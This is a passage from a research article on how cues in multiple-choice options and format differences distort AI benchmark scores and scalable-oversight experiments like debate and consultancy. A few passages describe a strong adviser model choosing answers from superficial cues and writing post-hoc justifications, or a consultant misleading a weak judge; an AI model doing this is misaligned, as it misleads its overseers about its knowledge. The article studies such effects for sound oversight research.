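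The stricter count is more relevant to oversight research. The judge can read the question, so she gains nothing from being able to guess it, but a cue that works without knowledge of the subject could help her unfairly. The stricter count is probably too low, though, because a model can both guess the question and notice a cue such as a missing unit on the same item.

### Whether models use the cues when they can read the question

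A cue in the options may not affect anyone who sees the whole question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this in natural language inference. They took examples that a classifier had labelled correctly from part of the text, and edited the remaining context so that a different label became right. Models trained on the full text still used the context, even when it contradicted a strong cue.

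Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran a comparable test on multiple-choice questions. They built 820 paired questions from six sets of commonsense and school science questions. Both questions in a pair offer the same two options, such as the sun and the rain, but each has a different right answer. A model that ignored the questions would choose the same option both times and score 50%. The researchers ranked 12 models on the original questions and again on the paired ones, and the two rankings agreed on the order of about 19 in every 20 pairs of models. They concluded that no model owed its rank to cues in the options.

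That is good evidence about rankings but weaker evidence about scores, because the ranking would stay the same if cues gave every model ten extra points. An oversight experiment depends on scores, since its result is the difference between a judge's accuracy with help and without it.

The most direct method is to change only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for AI judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's actions. It moves one cue but not the error, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. On the nitrogen problem, a researcher could replace "0" with "0 J/K" and show judges the full question with each version. If many judges chose 0 only when it had no unit, they were relying on the missing unit.

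### Why a low score does not prove the options clean

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a language inference set to show how a partial-input test can miss a cue. They put a code word in each sentence of a pair, chosen so that only the two words together gave the label. A classifier that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, but one that saw a single sentence could not use the code words. A choices-only test can miss cues in multiple-choice questions in a similar way. If the right option repeats an unusual word from the stem, a test-taker can spot the match, but a choices-only test can't detect this cue because it leaves out the stem.

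They found a milder case in real data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which would tell a person almost nothing, raised its score to 74.6%.

A model can miss a cue even when the cue is entirely in the options. Chandak and colleagues note that one classifier's score is only a lower limit on how well right options can be distinguished from wrong ones, because a better classifier might find more cues. Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer all 11,990 questions in the Ukrainian exam from the options alone, with each question's options in eight random orders, and discarded every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, also without seeing the stems. Of the 18 models other than Haiku, 14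 scored within about three points of what they would get just from their tendency to pick options in certain positions.

This matters particularly in oversight research, where the models differ in ability by design. A weak judge may be unable to guess the answer from the options alone, while the strong model that advises it can do so easily. In open consultancy, the strong model could then pick the right answer from how the options look and write a justification afterwards. The experimenters would overestimate its knowledge of the subject, and the judge would be weighing an argument that had played no part in the choice. The test is therefore worth running on both models.

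### Testing a set of 200 questions

Oversight sets are often small. Splitting GPQA Diamond in half leaves 99 questions for training. If a classifier trained on so few scores near chance, the options may not give away the answer, or the classifier may have had too little to learn from. Researchers can train on more of the set by using four-fifths of it for training and the remaining fifth for testing, then repeating this until they have tested every question. But each classifier would still learn from only about 160 examples.

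The score is also imprecise. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance level and n is the number of questions. For 200 questions with four options each, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of scores will then fall within 1.96 standard errors of chance, or between 19% and 31%.

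| Questions tested | Range around chance, four options | Range around chance, two options |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17–33% | 40–60% |
| 200 | 19–31% | 43–57% |
| 1,000 | 22–28% | 47–53% |
| 8,128 | 24–26% | 49–51% |

Suppose a cue gives away the answer to one question in ten and the model guesses on the rest. With four options, its expected score is 32.5%, and on 200 questions it would score above the 95% range for guessing only about two times in three. If the cue gives away one question in twenty, the test would detect it about one time in five. Ovcharov had this problem even with 400 questions, on which nine models appeared to score at chance. The small differences between them showed only on the full set.

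Repeating the test with the options in new orders removes the effect of position but doesn't make up for a shortage of questions. A model that tends to choose a certain option will often choose it in every order, so eight runs can provide little more evidence than one. Ovcharov reports that Haiku got 11.8% of the original questions right in all eight orders, while independent guessing would be expected to do so on only 0.2 questions out of 11,990. But a model that chose the same option in every order for some irrelevant reason would also be right all eight times on about a quarter of the questions. Haiku's average of 38.3% is better evidence that the options contain a cue to the answer, because irrelevant preferences would leave the average at 25%.

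For a set of this size, the most practical version of the test is to prompt several strong models. A high score is more informative than a low one, which shows only that those models found no large clues in the options. If the judges are people, researchers should also show the options to people like them. Ovcharov didn't test people, so his results don't show whether a lawyer would notice the clues that GPT-5.6 did.

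Researchers also need to test the options that the judge will see, because cutting four options to two can still leave clues to the answer. TruthfulQA made this cut after critics showed that picking the odd one out worked on the original set. Neither of two options can be the odd one out, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier still scored 83% on the new version.

### What cues do to an oversight experiment

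Suppose a judge chooses between two options, with a cue that gives away the answer to 20% of the questions, and guesses on the rest. Alone, she will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 60%. Now suppose a persuasive consultant, assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, misleads her so often that her accuracy on the questions without a cue falls to 40%. Her total is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52%. The consultant made her do worse than a coin toss on the questions without a cue, but her total is still above 50%, so comparing it with a coin toss would hide the harm.

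Testing the judge alone on the same options corrects part of this error. The experimenters would then see her overall accuracy fall by 8 points, from 60% to 52%, when it fell by 10 points on questions without a cue. A good protocol would also look weaker than it is. If debate raised her accuracy on questions without a cue from 50% to 70%, her overall accuracy would rise by 16 points instead of 20.

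The comparison works only if the cue helps the judge equally with and without the debate, and it may not. A debater defending the answer 0 on the nitrogen problem might repeat the number several times, and a judge who had missed the absent unit when working alone might now notice it. Her score would go up because of the cue, but the experimenters would credit the debate with explaining the thermodynamics.

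In ordinary use, a model's mistakes are not distractors that somebody wrote to go with a right answer, so her skill at spotting cues would not carry over there either. When Gemma answered the nitrogen problem without options, its wrong answer, 2.89 J/K, had a unit and a plausible number of decimal places.

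## How wrong options are written and how they give the answer away

The person who writes a hard question already has the right answer and must invent the wrong options. Most cues that give the answer away come from this step. Who writes the wrong options largely determines which cues appear.

### Where distractors come from

The expert who writes a question often writes its distractors too, sometimes by altering a true statement. In the Ukrainian exam that Ovcharov studied, a distractor in the question about children under 14 replaces the Civil Code's "personal non-property rights" with "property rights", which a lawyer might notice. Right options are also more likely to quote the law. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, and found a match for 58% of the right options and 44% of the distractors. When exactly one option in a question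 had a match, it was right 65% of the time. Only a fifth of the questions had exactly one match, so quotation explains little of what strong models learned from the options.

Writers also tend to choose distractors that are written about less often than the right answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, give the example of the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, where Paris is right and by far the most written about. For each question in three sets of science questions, they retrieved the Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the options as a group, then counted how many were closest to each option. Always picking the option with the most passages scored up to 9 points above chance. How often a term appeared in text did not reliably predict how well people recognised it, so a model may be better able than a human judge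 to use this cue.

Language models can write distractors cheaply, but their distractors often have the same bias towards rarer terms and may add a style of their own. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 questions. When Sonnet saw only the options, it chose the right answer for 38% of the questions with its own distractors and 27% with the originals. The difference could be chance with so few questions, but researchers can easily avoid the risk by having the distractors written by a model unrelated to the ones they test.

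A third method is to give models the question without options and use their wrong answers as distractors. Gemma's 2.88 J/K would be a good distractor for the nitrogen problem because it results from a real oversight. But the model that supplied a distractor will be especially likely to choose it, and other models probably will be too. Ovcharov kept only the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually got wrong when given the options, which selected for distractors that Haiku tends to choose. Ten of the twelve other models he compared chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, against the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated.

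Teachers can collect wrong options from people by trying out a question in free response and using the most common wrong answers as distractors. These are plausible because somebody has believed each of them. But many will be popular misconceptions, and a right answer that contradicts a misconception has a recognisable form, as the TruthfulQA case below shows. The method also takes a lot of work for expert questions. To have a 90% chance of seeing a mistake that one person in ten makes, a researcher needs 22 people (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). Skilled non-experts spent half an hour or more on a GPQA question, so at that rate 22 people would need at least eleven hours in total for one question.

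### Length and style

One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six: the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle apparatus, Golgi apparati, mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum. Each of the nine wrong options lists three. Chandak and colleagues cite this as a question that a test-taker can answer by picking the longest option. This usually happens because writers make the right option complete so that nobody can object to it, and take less trouble over the wrong ones.

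The item's second fault is that a biologist could also defend one of the distractors, "centrioles, lysosomes, microtubules". Bacteria have no centrioles or lysosomes, and hardly any have microtubules. The official answer is better only because it is more complete.

When people write the right answers and models write the wrong ones, the right answers can instead be shorter. HaluEval tests whether models can recognise hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. Its right answers average 2.3 words and its model-written wrong answers 11.2. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences give away the right answer. Its classifier uses six features of an answer: the number of words, their average length, their variety, how much the answer hedges, how many negations it contains and whether it opens with one. The last column of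 the table shows how often the classifier would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%.

| Question set | Right answers from | Wrong answers from | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | People | A model | 97% |
| MedHallu | Medical papers | A model | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | The set's authors | The set's authors | 72% |
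| PIQA | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | 51% |

The two sets with mixed authorship have the strongest cues, but PIQA's makers also filtered out questions with stylistic cues, so the comparison is not controlled. Cues can also carry over into later tests. HaluBench took 10,000 of its examples from HaluEval, and the classifier did almost equally well on those.

In their position paper on multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues recommend producing all the options in the same way. An expert can do that by writing every distractor herself, or by having a model write the distractors and reword the right answer. If a model rewords the answer, she has to check that it is still right.

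### The TruthfulQA case

*TruthfulQA* (2021) began as a free-response test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Each question had several right and wrong reference answers, many of them paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise an answer in different words. A multiple-choice version combined one right answer with four or five wrong ones. It was scored by computing the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model never compared the options. Other researchers later began to show models the whole list, and the paraphrases among the wrong answers became a cue to the right one.

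Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described this problem in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), using two rules that can be applied without seeing the question. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another, because only one can be right. In a question about whether water can be turned into wine, this rule eliminates "Jesus turned water into wine", because if that were right, "water can be turned into wine" would be right too. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. In the same question, three options begin with "Yes" and one begins with "No", and the "No" option is the official answer.

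On 256 questions, random guessing would score 22% and the odd-one-out rule 73%. Using whichever rule left fewer options would score 79.6%. The best published result at the time for a model that could read the questions was 80.8%. Those figures assume a person applies the rules. When Turner and Kurzeja had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply them, still without the questions, it scored 67%. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the first rule as Turner originally applied it, so 79.6% may be slightly too high.

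In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question. They chose each wrong option by hand to express the misconception, and kept it similar to the right one in length and format where they could. They also argued that earlier results were probably valid. If models had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer, they should have done better on the old version, but nearly all models did better on the new one.

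That argument rules out only heavy use of the cues. On questions a model can't answer, guessing would get half right on the two-option version and 22% on the old version. To score higher on the old version, the model would have to get more than half of those questions right there. It could use the cues to double its share of correct guesses to 44% and still score lower on the old version. Scores on the two versions were also highly correlated, but they would be if the cues had helped every model about equally.

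The new version has its own cues, since Chandak and colleagues' classifier had already scored 83% on it without the questions. Namjoo and colleagues traced part of the problem to negation. According to their online summary of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Using their six features, they correctly labeled 69% of individual answers as true or false, and 63% when they left out the count of negations. Careful wording can't do much about this, because the natural way to correct a misconception is to deny it.

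Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern until their classifier was close to chance, which left 476 of 790 pairs. As a further test, they had a language model generate 131 questions in which the false answer has the negation, the hedging or the extra length, and checked the questions by hand. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full set got only 27% of these right, evidently because it had learned the cues. After training on the reduced set, it got 45%. The reduced set is therefore better, but they cleaned it against only six features. Ovcharov's filtered exam looked clean when tested with Haiku but not with GPT-5.6, which is a reason to expect that a stronger classifier would still find cues in the reduced set.

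### Ten options or three

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors that expanded MMLU-Pro from four options to ten. In the BenchMarker audit by Balepur and colleagues, ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. If models either know an answer or guess blindly, fewer lucky guesses would explain about 4 of those 16 points. Some of the rest comes from harder questions, because MMLU-Pro also dropped easy ones and added others.

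Another part comes from faulty distractors. The share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%. These are estimates by AI judges, which agreed with human annotators about four times in five. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero", and a model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. The extra options take almost no work to produce, but an expert who wants to be sure of them has to check nine distractors instead of three.

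Research on school and university exams favours using fewer options instead. In item analysis, examiners look at which test-takers chose each option. A useful distractor attracts some people, mainly ones who do badly on the rest of the test. Removing a distractor that nobody picks doesn't change the results. Haladyna and Downing (1993), in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, applied item analysis to three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, including the right one. Michael Rodriguez combined 27 articles from 80 years of research and found that cutting four or five options to three made little difference to how well a test worked. He concluded, in a passage quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), that questions should have one right option and two plausible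 distractors.

Dropping a distractor also saves the writer time, which is why VU Amsterdam recommends three options to its teachers. Whether this makes up for the extra guessing depends on how long the stem takes to write. In the earlier GPQA example, the gap between experts and non-experts was 6.5 standard errors with 200 four-option questions, and it would be 5.8 with 200 three-option questions. If a stem with its right answer takes as long to write as one distractor, the expert can write 267 three-option questions in the same time, and the gap becomes 6.7. If the stem takes three times as long as a distractor, the expert can write only 240, and the gap is 6.3. Three options are therefore about as good as four for expert questions, and the quality of the distractors matters more. However, most of the evidence comes from students, and a weak judge model may still choose an option that no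 student would, so researchers should repeat the item analysis with their own judges.

### Rubrics and rewriting

Educators also use written rules. BenchMarker checks questions against a rubric of 19 rules. For example, the options should fit the stem grammatically, numerical options should be in order and only one option should be right. Sets drawn from student exams broke fewer of these rules than sets written by crowd workers or programs. Averaged over the 12 sets in the audit, models scored 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others.

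Correcting one fault often introduces another. GoldenSwag, the revision of HellaSwag, reduced the share of questions with more than one right option from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues also gave three models a list of the errors in TruthfulQA questions and asked them to correct the questions. The share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but over half of the rewritten questions had a new error. A non-expert can check most of the rules. The expert's time has to go into checking that every distractor is both wrong and plausible, which requires knowledge of the subject.

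Ovcharov replaced the distractors with true statements taken from the right answers to other questions in the same branch of law. Sonnet's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 39% to 17%, well below the 25% expected from chance, and he considers the new set just as easy to exploit. That seems too pessimistic if a guesser uses the obvious method of ruling out the option Sonnet prefers. The right answer is among the other three 83% of the time, so picking one of those at random would score 28%. Looking for the odd one out might work better, since the borrowed statements resembled one another more than they resembled the right answer.

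### Several correct options

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Test takers must select every true statement from a list and get no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone who tosses a coin for each of five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of getting credit. Eliminating one false statement also helps much less than in ordinary multiple choice, because it reveals nothing about the others.

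Differences in style remain, and Namjoo and colleagues' classifier could work on such a list unchanged because it labels answers one at a time. If it labeled 69% of statements correctly, as it did on TruthfulQA, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 16% of the time, five times as often as flipping a coin for each one.

The Swiss law questions in Ovcharov's study use a variant of this format, with options such as "i and iii". The options alone don't reveal the answer, but a judge also reads the numbered statements in the stem, and a true statement may still be longer or more carefully worded than a false one.

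The expert needs to be more certain with these formats because she has to commit to an answer on every statement, rather than defend one answer as the best of four as in ordinary multiple choice. If another specialist would dispute one statement in twenty, 23% of five-statement questions and 40% of ten-statement questions would contain at least one disputed statement.

### Distractors that a model has to defend

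In a debate, a model has to argue for the distractor, so the distractor needs to be defensible as well as wrong. The nitrogen problem's 3.2 J/K is hard to defend because no natural mistake leads to it. A debater would have to invent a calculation, which a judge could reject by checking the arithmetic. A debater defending 2.88 J/K could present a correct calculation for the gas and leave out the surroundings. To notice the omission, the judge would need the kind of help that debate is supposed to provide.

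A distractor can also be too easy to defend. Suppose a debater persuades the judge that bacteria lack centrioles, lysosomes and microtubules. The experimenters will record a mistake, although the judge has accepted a true statement. This will happen more often on faulty questions as debaters get better at bringing out the facts, which will make debate look worse.

Choosing the most convincing distractor makes it more likely that the supposedly wrong answer in a debate is actually right. Balepur and colleagues cite a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. Suppose 22% of ten-option questions contain one distractor that is actually right. An experimenter who picks a distractor at random will use the faulty one in about 2% of debates, while one who always picks the most convincing distractor may use it in as many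 as 22%.

The writer can reduce the risk by recording, for each distractor, the mistake that leads to it. For 2.88 J/K the note would be "counts only the gas", which another chemist can confirm in a minute. A biologist who tried to write such a note for the centrioles option would find no mistake to record. Most experts may be unable to find three such mistakes for a hard question, but a debate between two answers needs only one.

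## Experiments that ask the same question in both formats

Guesses, partial knowledge and cues in the distractors can all raise a multiple-choice score. To measure their combined effect, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the options, and grade both sets of answers against the same reference answers. A difference in accuracy then can't come from one format having harder questions.

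A model can get a question right in both formats, wrong in both, right only with the options, or right only without them. The gap between its two scores is the difference between the last two groups, so the gap can be small even when many results change. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven models judged six clinical cases in both formats, with the same patient, image and question. Of the 42 verdicts, 16 changed between formats. Six were passes only with the options, and ten were passes only without them. Six of those ten came from one case, about a degenerating neck, so the result is weak evidence that free response is easier in general. Some verdicts might also have changed if the models had answered twice in the same format.

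Most larger experiments find higher scores with options, for several possible reasons:

- Guessing: the model picks at random when it doesn't know.
- Elimination and recognition: it rules out distractors, or recognises an answer that it could not have recalled.
- Feedback: it sees that its own answer is not on the list and tries again, as Gemma failed to do on the nitrogen problem.
- Vague stems: the question has no single answer until the options supply one.

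A vague stem may make the free-response score too low while leaving the multiple-choice score fair. A strict grader that rejects correct paraphrases has the same effect.

### Medical exams and news

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) paired medical multiple-choice questions with free-response versions in a set called FreeMedQA. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39 percentage points lower on average without the options. The researchers then hid more and more of each question's stem. With the whole stem hidden, the models still scored 6.7 points above chance in multiple choice, and GPT-4o got 37.3% right. The models' free-response scores were close to zero. Cues that work without the stem therefore account for much less than the 39-point gap, most of which must come from how models use the stem and options together.

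Better models may lose less accuracy when the answer options are removed. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports two rounds of tests on 191 questions for the UK medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 88% with options and 68% without in the first round, then 94% and 82% in the second, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 12.

The gap is still large in recent models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 questions from medical exams and a bank of practice questions. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, lost the least, falling from 89.8% to 65.9%, and was the most accurate model without options. MedGemma 4B and 27B, two Google models specialised in medicine, lost the most, at 40 and 38 percentage points.

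Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options. Their token counts point to another possible explanation, that some models lost points partly because they did less reasoning without options. MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question in free response, and most of those were the question itself, so it can have written hardly any reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest loss, used about 5,700 tokens per question in multiple choice and 530 in free response.

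The gap also appears outside medicine. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about details in that day's BBC reports. They ran one day's questions in both formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots scored 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without options, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered fewer questions than the others, to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

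### How much of the gap is guessing

Under the formula for blind guessing, having four or more options adds at most 25 points to a model's free-response score, so guessing can't account for the full 39-point gap in FreeMedQA. It could account for some smaller gaps. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test on videos of tutoring sessions, two models scored 56% and 60% with four options and about 12 points lower without them. Guessing alone would typically add 13 or 14 points.

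Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, converted questions from each format to the other. They added five distractors to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written for free response. They also removed the options from MMLU-Pro questions, keeping only the questions that a language model judged answerable without them. The table compares their results and the earlier ones with what guessing would predict.

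| Questions | Models | Options | Score without options | Score predicted from guessing | Score with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | Mean of 12 | 4 | 51% | 63% | 82% |
| News | Six chatbots | 5 | 70–71% | 76–77% | 87% |
| Tutoring videos | Two | 4 | 44–48% | 58–61% | 56–60% |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 49% | 58% | 77% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B | 6 | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro, selected stems | GPT-5 mini | 10 | 86% | 87% | 87% |
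| MMLU-Pro, selected stems | Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 61% | 65% | 71% |

Guessing explains GPT-5 mini's whole loss on the selected MMLU-Pro questions and nearly all of the loss for GPT-4.1, which fell from 81.0% to 78.7%. But on SimpleQA, all four models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 11 to 20 points higher with options than guessing alone would predict. SimpleQA's questions were originally written without options, so vague stems can't explain the difference. The models must have been eliminating distractors, recognising answers or using the options as feedback.

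The subject matter may explain the difference between the two sets. Many MMLU-Pro questions require a calculation, which a strong model can do without seeing the options. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and a model may remember a name just well enough to pick it from six options but not to produce it. News questions are about particular facts too, and they also show a larger gap between formats than guessing would explain.

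Guessing also affects comparisons between models. In the medical experiment, each developer's larger model outscored its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. They are right, and guessing is enough to explain the effect. With four options, guessing shrinks any lead by a quarter, which would reduce 13.4 points to 10.05, close to the observed 10.1. Any other effect of removing the options lowered the larger and smaller models' scores by about the same number of points.

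Elimination can have a stronger effect. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes answer pooling, which groups questions that share a passage and has the model find each answer in a common pool of options. The pool contains more plausible alternatives, so ruling out a few obvious ones helps less. On the reading test QuALITY, six models that scored above 80% in ordinary multiple choice lost at most 14 points, while five that scored below 77% lost 15 to 24. The best model's lead over the worst grew from 25 points to 46. Correcting for blind guessing alone would have raised it only to about 33.

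A control experiment showed that pool size was not the cause. When the researchers kept the pool the same size but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages, every text model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. In experiments that use QuALITY with a weak model as judge, the judge's unaided score may therefore depend heavily on how easy the wrong options are to dismiss.

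### Stems that depend on their options

In the medical experiment, the researchers did not screen out stems that depend on their options. One stem reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". A dentist could finish that sentence correctly in dozens of ways, and a grader with one reference answer would reject nearly all of them. The stem comes from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian entrance exams. The models lost an average of 36 points on MedMCQA, compared with 29 and 28 on the other two sets. A larger share of vague stems or harder facts would each explain the bigger drop, and the scores alone don't show which is responsible.

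A researcher can discard vague stems or rewrite them, and the choice makes a large difference to the result. Liu and colleagues rewrote questions in four sets, three of which include images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, GPT-5 scored 79.2% in the original format and 59.5% after rewriting. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 mini lost 14.9 points after rewriting, although it had lost only 1.4 points on the stems that could stand alone.

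Some of the rewritten questions set a different task. When a question depended heavily on its options, the researchers turned each option into a statement for the model to mark true or false. This applied to about a fifth of the questions in MMMU and MMLU-Pro and to half of those in EMMA, a set of science problems with images. Judging every statement is harder than picking the best one, so the drop in scores after rewriting reflects both the hidden options and the harder task.

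Chandak and colleagues kept only the 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions that two reviewers both considered specific enough to have a single answer without the options. Accuracy on these questions still fell by over 20% without the options, and the best model they tested in mid-2025 scored 60%. Guessing would raise a score of 60% to 70%, which accounts for only part of the drop. Elimination and feedback are the most likely explanations for the rest, though the reviewers may have missed some vague questions, since it can take a specialist to see that a question in quantum chemistry has two defensible answers.

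### Reasoning before the options appear

Another way to separate the causes is to control when the model sees the list. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown did this in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, whose July 2025 version covers 25 models and 15 question sets. They compared three main conditions:

- Question only: the model reasons and gives a free response.
- Options first: the model sees the options, then reasons and picks one.
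- Options last: the model reasons and answers without the options, then sees them and picks the one that best fits its answer.

In the options-last condition, ordinary models had to pick a letter immediately, but reasoning models could think again after seeing the options. The researchers used text searches to remove stems that referred to their options, such as those containing "which of the following".

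All models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 20 to 30 points higher when given the options first than when given only the question, and reasoning models gained even more. Adding the expected benefit of blind guessing to the free-response scores did not close the gap for most reasoning models. Small models often did worse with options than without. Some of the wrong options were answers that other models had given, and these may have misled the small models.

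One simple explanation is that a model makes a mistake, finds that its answer isn't listed and picks the nearest option, which happens to be right. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options first but wrong with the question only. Picking the nearest option accounted for about 23% of these among reasoning models. The share was much higher for some other models, including Gemma 3 27B (59%), which also picked the nearest option on the nitrogen problem, and the smaller Gemma 3 12B (86%).

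*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports the same behaviour in more recent models. Some wrote that their result was not among the options, then chose the closest one.

Comparing options first with options last is more informative, because both conditions let the model guess or match a roughly correct answer to the list. If it does better with options first, it has probably used the options during its reasoning. Some models worked out the right answer and then picked the wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if a model was right either in the options-last condition or with the question only. Even so, the three largest ordinary models did better with options first. So did the Qwen3 reasoning models, which the researchers prevented from reasoning a second time.

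This is good evidence that large models use the list of options to guide their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they eliminate distractors or use the list as feedback. It also doesn't fully rule out vague stems as an explanation, because a model that misreads a vague question may spend all its reasoning on the wrong problem, and quickly choosing an option at the end can't correct that.

Chandak and colleagues found more direct signs of feedback in the responses of the 17 models they compared. The models usually began a multiple-choice question as if it were free response. If their result was not on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one, which made their multiple-choice responses longer. An adviser in an oversight experiment has the same chance to catch a wrong result if it picks its answer from a list. When a user asks it an ordinary question, it has no list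 to check against, so the user sees its first wrong result.

### "None of the above"

Elimination works only if the right answer is on the list. To make it less reliable, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "none of the above". They replaced the right answer in one question out of every k, where k is the number of options, and a randomly chosen distractor in the rest. A model that always picks "none of the above" therefore scores no better than chance.

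Most reasoning models lost 10 to 20 points when "none of the above" appeared in the list they saw after their first round of reasoning. A model could lose that much just by never picking this option. If it scored 80% on four-option questions, it would now miss every question where "none of the above" is right, a quarter of the total, and its score would fall to about 60%. DeepSeek-R1 70B was less extreme, picking the new option in 58% of the cases where it was right and avoiding it in 94% of the cases where it was wrong.

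A model can score low on this test even if it has the relevant knowledge. When Liu and colleagues replaced the right answer in every question, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the selected MMLU-Pro questions fell from 71% to 23%. Yet it had answered 61% of the same questions correctly in free response, so it often picked a distractor even though it could produce the missing answer. In one of their examples, a smaller model recognised a picture of a forest, correctly rejected "home" as a description of it, and then chose "home" because "forest" was not on the list. The test therefore measures whether a model will reject every option on a list, which is a different skill from producing the right answer. A judge needs that skill when both of the answers she is shown may be wrong.

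### People and models lose different amounts

People also took the FreeMedQA test, and their scores were 22 points lower without the options, compared with 39 points lower for the models. If the questions had four options, blind guessing could add at most 25 points. That could explain the whole human loss if the people knew few of the answers, but not the whole loss for the models.

The difference matters for sandwiching experiments, which depend on the gap between the model and the people it helps. By these figures, the models' lead over the people was 17 points larger with options than without. A researcher who measured that lead with multiple-choice questions, and then had people check the model's free responses, would overestimate the model's lead over its judges. The figure would differ for other people and newer models, so the researcher should test both the judges and the model in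 the format the experiment will use.

Format also determines how many wrong answers a judge has to catch. On 200 questions like those in the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna would give about 20 wrong answers with answer options and 68 without them. The larger number makes it easier to measure whether a judge can spot mistakes. But if some of the 68 are reasonable answers to vague questions, a judge will lose marks for accepting answers that an expert would also accept.

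### Whether the ranking of models changes

Researchers who only want to know which of two models is stronger may not need the free-response score. Suzgun and colleagues found that six chatbots ranked the same in both formats, whichever AI grader they used. However, those chatbots were easy to rank because their scores in the main multiple-choice test ranged from 69% to 96%. Among the 12 models in the medical experiment, 60 of the 66 pairs kept their order. MedGemma 27B fell the most, from fifth place with options to eighth without, perhaps partly because its free responses were very short.

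Answer pooling changed model rankings more when the questions involved images or video. The correlation between models' ranks in ordinary multiple choice and with pooled options was 0.87 to 0.97 on text sets and 0.65 to 0.82 on image or video sets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in ordinary multiple choice but fell behind it with pooled options.

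Chandak and colleagues found statistically significant changes in model rankings between the two formats on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that ranked higher in free response, while WizardLM 2 and several other models with downloadable weights ranked lower. The researchers suggest this is because companies tune their chat models to write answers. That is plausible, since training can change the two scores in opposite directions. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for right answers, its MMMU score rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with options and fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. An experimenter who uses multiple-choice scores to choose between two similar models may therefore pick the one that is worse at answering without options.

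## Studies of how reliably free responses can be graded

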